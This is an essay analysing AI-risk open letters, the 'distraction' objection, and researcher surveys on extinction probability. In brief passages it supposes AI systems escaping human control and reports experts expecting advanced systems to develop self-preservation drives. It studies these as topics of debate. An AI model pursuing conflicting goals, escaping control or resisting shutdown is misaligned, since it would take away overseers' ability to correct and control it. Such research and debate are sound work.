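The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) contains almost nothing to disagree with. Its signers agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should study how to reap them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Its only remark on the problem of control is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The institute eventually counted 11,251 signatures.

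Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom signed the open letter, and so did Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who thought fears that AI might destroy humanity were far-fetched. Because both camps were happy to sign, the signatures were almost no evidence about whether those fears were justified. They were better evidence that mainstream researchers considered AI safety a proper subject for research.

Journalists still reported the letter as a warning. Popular Science complained in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that CNET and the BBC had run alarming headlines without interviewing anybody behind the letter, and that reporters kept repeating remarks by Musk and Hawking. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that a machine takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". After Musk announced his $10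 million gift, the magazine added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The letter suited so many people that even a sympathetic reporter misjudged what its organisers wanted.

Eight years later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked for much more. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody can understand or reliably control, and raised the prospect of mass propaganda, the automation of all jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. It also proposed measures including new regulators, watermarks for AI-generated material and legal liability for harm,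 and cited 12 works to support its opening claim.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its single sentence reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that the statement was short because he wanted to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or remedies, and thought that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*).

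The extinction statement attracted people who had not signed the longer pause letter. Few employees of the leading AI companies had signed the letter, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic then signed the extinction statement, which did not call for a pause. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the statement's 22 words hardly offered more nuance.

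The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until the public firmly supports building such systems and scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and keep control of them. This makes scientific authority part of the demand itself, because the ban could last as long as scientists' present disagreement does.

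| Statement | What the signers ask for | Reasons in the text | Some prominent signers | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | Research on making AI robust and beneficial | Steady progress, huge potential benefits, unspecified pitfalls | Russell, Hinton, LeCun, Hawking, Musk, Yudkowsky | 11,251 |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months on the largest systems, and regulation | A race that nobody controls; propaganda, job losses, loss of control | Bengio, Musk, Steve Wozniak | 31,810 |
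| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | None | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Bill Gates | More than 350 at launch |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition, with two conditions for lifting it | A preamble listing dangers from economic obsolescence to extinction | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon | 134,015 |

The number of signatures does not rise as the texts get shorter, because it also depends on how widely an organiser invites the public to sign. Cutting the text did affect who signed. The heads of three leading AI companies could accept a sentence that committed them to nothing in particular. The superintelligence statement is only eight words longer, but it would have stopped work that several companies had announced as their goal, and none of their chief executives are on the institute's list of notable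 signers.

### What a reader can infer from a signature

A signature on the extinction statement shows that the signer thinks the danger deserves serious public effort, but not how probable she thinks it is. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, sets out a principle of risk management that explains why: the worse a possible disaster, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both sign sincerely, even if one expects the danger within five years and the other within a century.

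People who sign the same statement may fear different events. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two routes to extinction. In one, AI causes a disaster through accident or misuse, for instance by helping a small group make a biological weapon. In the other, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with ours and escapes human control. A signer who worries only about biological weapons lends no support to the claim that machines might take over, but a newspaper reader will probably count her name as support for it.

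A signature also doesn't show what the signer wants governments to do. The week before the statement appeared, Altman and two colleagues proposed cooperation between companies, more research and an international agency for AI safety. These measures would have let OpenAI keep building more powerful systems, while others who feared extinction wanted that work to stop.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) claimed more than the sentence it announced. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signers had agreed only that both deserved priority. It also described the coalition of experts as "establishing" this risk as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can establish that the signers hold an opinion, but not that it is correct, and the statement gives no reasons for it.

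A longer text gives more reasons, but people sign long texts without accepting all of them. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports why early signers of the pause letter signed it. The two MIT students sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not envision the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

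They signed because they wanted AI development to slow down and hoped that a public statement would make developers, regulators or the public pay attention. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that signers ask whether "on average the sentiment is aligned" with their beliefs. The sample was small and self-selected, and signers with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Still, it shows that some experts signed without agreeing with the letter's main demand.

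Signers of the extinction statement accepted very little, but readers know exactly what it was. The pause letter gives readers a detailed case without showing which parts of it any particular signer believes. Organisers could help by publishing each signer's reasons next to the name.

The 350 signatures on the one-sentence statement from Hendrycks's centre are not fully independent, so they are much weaker evidence than 350 separate investigations would be. The centre first showed the statement to a few eminent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, and it then spread to several AI companies, where employees signed it. Hinton's support made signing safer for others, and employees whose chief executive had signed may have been influenced by more than the evidence.

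### Forged names and famous names

Readers can check an argument for mistakes, but they have to take a list of signatures on trust. The pause letter went online with several false signatures, including those of Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and LeCun, which were added by pranksters, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute confirmed to the newsletter Pirate Wires that Altman's and Gates's signatures were fake. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* noted that Altman's signature had made him seem to be telling his own company to stop training its next model.

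The Future of Life Institute blamed the false signatures on people who had shared the letter on social media before its official release, which let others maliciously add names before the institute was ready to check them. It removed the forgeries and stopped displaying new signatures until it had verified them. It says that it now confirms email addresses, filters out duplicates and has a staff member review each name. The Center for AI Safety checked signatures on the extinction statement by email or personal contact, and Altman and Gates did sign this one. A supporter commenting on the forum post *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics* thought that focusing on public figures made it easier to check signatures quickly.

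The forged signatures were an administrative failure and had no bearing on whether the letter's arguments were right. But the institute was asking the public to trust its list of signatories, and the forgeries gave early readers good reason not to.

In 2025 the problem was that many of the real signers knew little about AI. Bloomberg's headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), named the prince before the deep learning pioneer, much as The Independent had singled out Hawking in 2014. The institute's own announcement had invited this kind of coverage. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (dated 2026 on the institute's website) lists Hinton, Bengio and five Nobel laureates alongside the actor Stephen Fry, the musician will.i.am and the broadcaster Glenn Beck.

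Prince Harry's signature is no evidence about whether engineers could control a superintelligence. It has slightly more bearing on the statement's demand for public support, since he is one member of the public. The political range of the signers is more informative. Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, agree about very little, so the fact that both signed suggests that opposition to superintelligence is not confined to one party. That may matter a great deal to a legislator, but it doesn't make the danger any more probable.

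The signers also gave very different reasons. Fry objected to a power that people could neither understand nor control. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that use AI to "groom our kids" and sell advertising. The signers did not agree on what they were asking for either. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "experts want to ban it", while Russell said in the same document that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

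Tegmark also said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The institute's poll had found that 5% supported the existing, unregulated state of AI development, and he seems to have counted everybody else as an opponent of the race. A more direct question in the same poll found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. That was already a majority, and exaggerating it made the claim easy for critics to attack.

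### The organisers' case

The organisers' main argument for signed statements is that they help experts speak openly. In its preamble to the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It hoped to "open up discussion" and to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously, so that everyone would know this and know that the others knew it too.

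Researchers who worry privately but think they are alone tend to keep quiet, which convinces their colleagues that nobody is worried. A public list of names can break this cycle. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private, and said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers".

This argument is better than it may look to someone who distrusts appeals to authority. Like Alexander's 2015 list, the signatures are direct evidence that some eminent researchers are worried, but not of how many of their colleagues agree.

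The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say* quotes an email in which Hendrycks also made a political argument: "We need widespread acknowledgment of the stakes before we can have useful policy discussions". Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the pause letter, hoped it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals.

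There is fairly good evidence that the statements reached officials. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, according to a critical review of the literature on existential risk (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). Price observes that the question had also reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. The Future of Life Institute says its pause letter prompted UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, to urge faster progress on AI ethics.

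It is harder to say how much of this was due to the signatures. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had met President Biden earlier in the month that the extinction statement appeared. Von der Leyen's speech is the clearest case of the statement's influence because she used its words. Officials who took the subject seriously did not necessarily adopt the organisers' policies. The six-month pause never happened, and California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft.

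The evidence that the statements changed researchers' behaviour is weaker. Hendrycks was describing his own project, and nobody can tell from the signatures whether people who hadn't signed began to speak more freely. The organisers at least still find the method worthwhile, and in November 2026 the Center for AI Safety used it to criticise a single company, Anthropic.

### The distraction objection

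Some of the strongest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. The first item in its references is a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors on that paper replied three days after the letter appeared. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) accepts some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks, but says that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow them. It also says that talk of powerful digital minds diverts attention from what companies are doing now, and lists the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

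They also object that describing AI systems as minds moves responsibility from the companies to their products. They want regulations that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs. They also want to give a say to the people AI already affects, including gig workers, artists and migrants at automated borders.

Their charge that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms is too strong. The letter asks whether machines should flood our information channels with propaganda, and states that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. But it does not mention the people who label data or filter disturbing material for low pay, and it focuses on systems more powerful than those already in use.

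Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* notes that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Tegmark replied that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, and that citing researchers implied only that their work supported one sentence, not that they endorsed the rest of the letter.

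That reply doesn't help much, because the sentence was itself in dispute. It cites research as having shown profound risks from AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Emily Bender, another of the four, answered that the risks in their paper were never about AI being too powerful. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had a similar complaint. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which the letter cites, argues that the social and political harms of existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity. The paper undermines the letter's use of it, but also weakens any sharp division between present harms and existential risk.

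The institute answered the distraction charge in its FAQs. It called present harms "deeply concerning", pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and other measures against them, and denied that people must choose between addressing present harms and future risks. Hendrycks's press release also mentioned present harms, but his one-sentence statement did not, and few people who read the statement go on to read the press release. Shortening the statement had made it easier to sign, but it also invited criticism for its omissions.

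*Nature* took the critics' side in a June 2023 editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price, who had signed the 2015 letter, objected that *Nature*'s editors lacked the expertise to dismiss the concern so confidently. He argued that wrongly ignoring a risk of extinction would do so much harm that anyone who wants to set it aside needs an exceptionally strong case. This is a good reason to keep studying the risk, but it doesn't settle how much attention the risk should get, which is what the critics were disputing.

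Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the objection in two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation;
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders concentrate their legislation on possible future systems.

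The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a defender of the warnings has to reject at least one.

Swoboda and colleagues question both premises and conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. Executives were influential before the debate began, and companies in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the dangers of their products. They also point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. They reject the second premise because attention is not always a fixed quantity, though they concede there may be some trade-offs.

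The paper's request for evidence of cause and effect is justified, since the critics had mostly not supplied it. But its reconstruction of their objection requires them to show all four effects, when one would be enough to cause some distraction. The California evidence shows only that warnings of catastrophe did not crowd out every other AI law in one state. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised three of the four statements. The paper discloses this, and its arguments don't depend on who made them, but readers who rely on its verdict should know about it.

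Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated the risks and benefits of AI.

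The headlines about extinction strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which remained more prominent in participants' minds. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction even rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

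In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The published figures for that experiment imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

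These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. However, they tested brief exposure to headlines, not signed statements or years of news coverage. They also measured individual opinions, while Gebru and her colleagues were mainly concerned with what regulators and companies do. One problem could more easily displace another in a parliamentary committee than in a person's mind, because the committee has limited time to draft bills.

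*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but regards the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation as an open question. Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

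Swoboda and colleagues offer some evidence about institutions, noting that organisations working on AI ethics have continued to receive funding. But those organisations might have received more if nobody had talked about extinction. To find out, researchers would need to compare how grants, regulators' staff and legislative time were divided before and after the 2023 statements, and to separate their effect from ChatGPT's.

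## Surveys of AI researchers and estimates of extinction risk

An open letter shows that its signatories are worried, but not how worried other researchers are. Surveys can include researchers who would not sign a letter, and can record each respondent's estimate of the probability of extinction. Campaigners have relied heavily on the results, above all on the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction.

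### The dispute of 2016

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* cited polls of researchers, and the first prominent public dispute over such polls was about his. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on a short questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, which asked when machines would reach human-level intelligence and what risks would follow. In September 2016, Oren Etzioni responded with his own poll, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

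In a one-question survey, Etzioni asked the elected fellows of a leading AI society when we would achieve superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) replied. Nobody expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

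Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked respondents about a threat. Russell had taken the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had used an answer from one of the researchers best known for worrying about AI as evidence that experts weren't worried. Bostrom also expected superintelligence later than many of the experts he had surveyed. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the same answers would have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

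They were right about this. A date is not evidence about danger unless we assume that distant dangers don't matter, which people who worried about AI had already rejected. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) puts human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but argues that research should begin because it might take several decades.

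Dafoe and Russell wrote that more than half of the highly cited researchers in Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. This statistic also needs care, because the 15% combines "on balance bad" outcomes with existential catastrophe. Only 29 of the 100 researchers in that group replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data.

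### From 162 answers to "half of AI researchers"

In March 2023 the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. The number came from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the previous summer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes that survey and a larger one from 2023.

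The team contacted people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) took part. To keep the survey short and test the effect of wording, the team gave many questions only to random subsets of participants. The slogan is based on a question that 162 participants answered, about the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so at least half of the 162 gave 10% or more. The slogan generalizes from about 81 conference authors to half of all AI researchers and omits the wording about disempowerment.

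Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, checked the claim in 2023. She objected that only 162 people had answered the question and they came from the small minority who chose to take part in the survey.

The small number of answers is the lesser problem. If the 162 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. AI Impacts repeated the question in 2023, when 661 people answered it and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. Grace writes in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the method, that nearly everybody who took the 2023 survey answered some version of the extinction question. The count for any one version includes only a fraction of them.

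The low response rate is a harder objection to answer. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers at six publication venues and heard from 2,778, or about 15%. When asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. From the survey alone, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 7%, if all the nonrespondents would have given a lower probability, to about 92%, if they would all have given 10% or more.

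Other evidence makes the extremes unlikely. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid participants $50 to give people without strong opinions a reason to reply. Of those who began the survey, 95% finished it, so few people quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Grace also found that participants who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as the whole group.

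This last check is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result. It also makes the result less impressive as expert opinion, because people who could hardly remember thinking about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. Only about 10% of participants said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of such machines. Those who had thought more about these impacts gave similar or slightly higher probabilities, so ignorance doesn't explain the worry either.

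### The effect of wording

The 2023 survey asked about extinction or something close to it in four ways.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, assuming machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
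| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The second and last rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should roughly agree.

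The gap between the wordings is smaller than the medians suggest. People often answer such questions in round numbers, many of them with 5% or 10%. If 47% of a group says 10% or more, the median is 5%, but if 51% does, the median is 10%. Harris and Raskin used the wording with the highest median, and their number would have been half as large if the share of respondents answering 10% or more had been four percentage points lower.

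Reporters could also choose between the median and the mean. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) gave experts' "average estimate" as 5%, which was the median. The mean answer to the question in the table's second row was higher, at 16.2% according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), because a minority gave very high numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the same survey for a mean of 14.4% within 100 years. Each figure is a fair summary of some of the answers, but a reader who saw only the median would get a very different impression from one who saw only a mean.

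Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking such questions promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. There is some evidence that wording can greatly affect the answers. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers make the same mistake, since someone who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems reasonable, although nobody has repeated the experiment on AI researchers.

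Grace concedes that participants may have been thinking of disempowerment or other terrible outcomes, and she sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of their estimates. Anyone who shortens the result to "a 10% chance of extinction" therefore claims more than the researchers who ran the survey do.

The surveys also contain results that campaigners seldom quote. In 2023, 68% of participants thought good outcomes from human-level machines more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Fifty-five percent thought people's concerns about AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstanding AI research. The share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, although ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement had all appeared between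 the two surveys. But support for giving AI safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

### Surveys since 2023

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed nearly 100,000 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. They criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future, and for offering them no other way to describe their concerns. Their own main question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

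In a survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Most respondents (87%) said that the benefits equalled or outweighed the risks. The team's article for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, is subtitled "Our survey suggests not".

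This conclusion goes too far. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which she can already see, and her answers would be consistent with both surveys. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, misinformation also ranked highest. O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about "alignment and control" separately from existential risk, at 4%, though some of these concern the same danger. Their survey shows that existential risk isn't most AI researchers' main worry, a useful finding because a public that hears mainly about extinction could easily think it is.

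Their sample is larger than AI Impacts' but probably less representative. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the survey, and the answers they analysed came from about 4% of those they invited.

In the most recent survey, reported in November by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35% said slower progress would make them more optimistic, while 39% preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted in three years of rapid advances, but the two surveys asked different questions of different people, so they can't show by how much.

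Estimates also depend on the definition of "catastrophe". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgements from 272 experts, who thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a much higher threshold, asking a panel of experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. By 2100, the figures rise to 2% and 10%.

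Even careful organisers can misdescribe their results. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier announcement from the same panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The question had instead asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best. The institute corrected its description after a reader objected.

### Can anyone estimate P(doom)?

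Reporters also quote individual researchers. CBS News based the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) on one person's estimate. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

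These numbers are answers to different questions, so they aren't directly comparable. If Williams thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 35%. A listener who hears only "70%" can't tell that it assumes neither will happen.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways of justifying a probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting the accidents of similar drivers, but no class of past events is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth because they have a well-tested theory of how it moves, but nobody has such a theory of advanced AI. The third way is personal judgement, which is credible when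 the person has a good record on similar questions, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of small risks are accurate. Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which for an event that doesn't happen is the square of the probability they gave it. The penalty is 0.0009 for someone who said 3% and 0.000016 for someone who said 0.4%, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50%. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every small risk sevenfold and still have an excellent score.

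If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has grounds for saying 10%, LeCun's "effectively zero" is equally unfounded. Their objection gives critics of the warnings a reason to reject the numbers, but not to think the risk is small.

Grace offers the best reply. A government that rushes or restrains a technology is acting on some guess about harms and benefits, even if nobody writes it down. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide. She also sees a more modest use for the surveys. Even if every individual probability is unreliable, the results refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk.

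Both sides can be right, because many decisions don't depend on the exact number. Testing powerful systems for dangerous abilities is probably worthwhile whether the risk is 0.4% or 10%. A halt of many years might be worthwhile at 10% but not at 0.4%, so anyone who wants one needs a better basis for the number than a survey can provide. Grace herself says the forecasts should prompt more urgent analysis rather than action on the exact figures.

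The surveyed researchers' other forecasts support her caution. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same odds of machines being able to do every job until 2116, even though a job is little more than a collection of tasks. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of which solved open problems.

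Survey results can also be counted twice. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered an AI Impacts question. It warns that the answers probably echo published polls of experts. Treating the models as 241 more experts would therefore count the old surveys again.

### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to improve on quick guesses. Experts and superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments and had incentives to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

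*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, for which Grace and colleagues report medians of 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for general experts on existential risk. Specialists in nuclear and biological risks, who had no special knowledge of AI, gave 2%. The groups of experts were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts, 0.49% to 10%, overlapped slightly with the superforecasters' interval.

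One explanation is that people who fear extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it. This kind of selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50% before the discussion, ten times the median in AI Impacts' survey. Another explanation is that superforecasters are used to questions on which little changes from year to year, and gave too little weight to a technology that was about to change a lot.

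The institute later found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on nearer questions and that both had underestimated the pace of AI progress. This doesn't favour either explanation. To tell whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate, we would need to watch about a hundred comparable dangers and see whether three came true or none, but there is only one danger of this kind.

Superforecasters and experts both think AI will probably do serious harm, and superforecasters are not always the more optimistic group. In the institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while the median expert gave 62%. In the tournament, the two groups disagreed about whether such harm could extend to human extinction.

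### What AI experts know about the argument

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters of beliefs that help explain what their opinions are based on. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The clusters are loose. Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25, so many experts could hold views from both.

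His abstract reports that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the results section gives 77%). In the same sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. These respondents may have meant only that someone should monitor the problem, so agreement with the first statement is not necessarily a strong endorsement of the warnings.

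According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in Field's detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the majority had at most heard the name.

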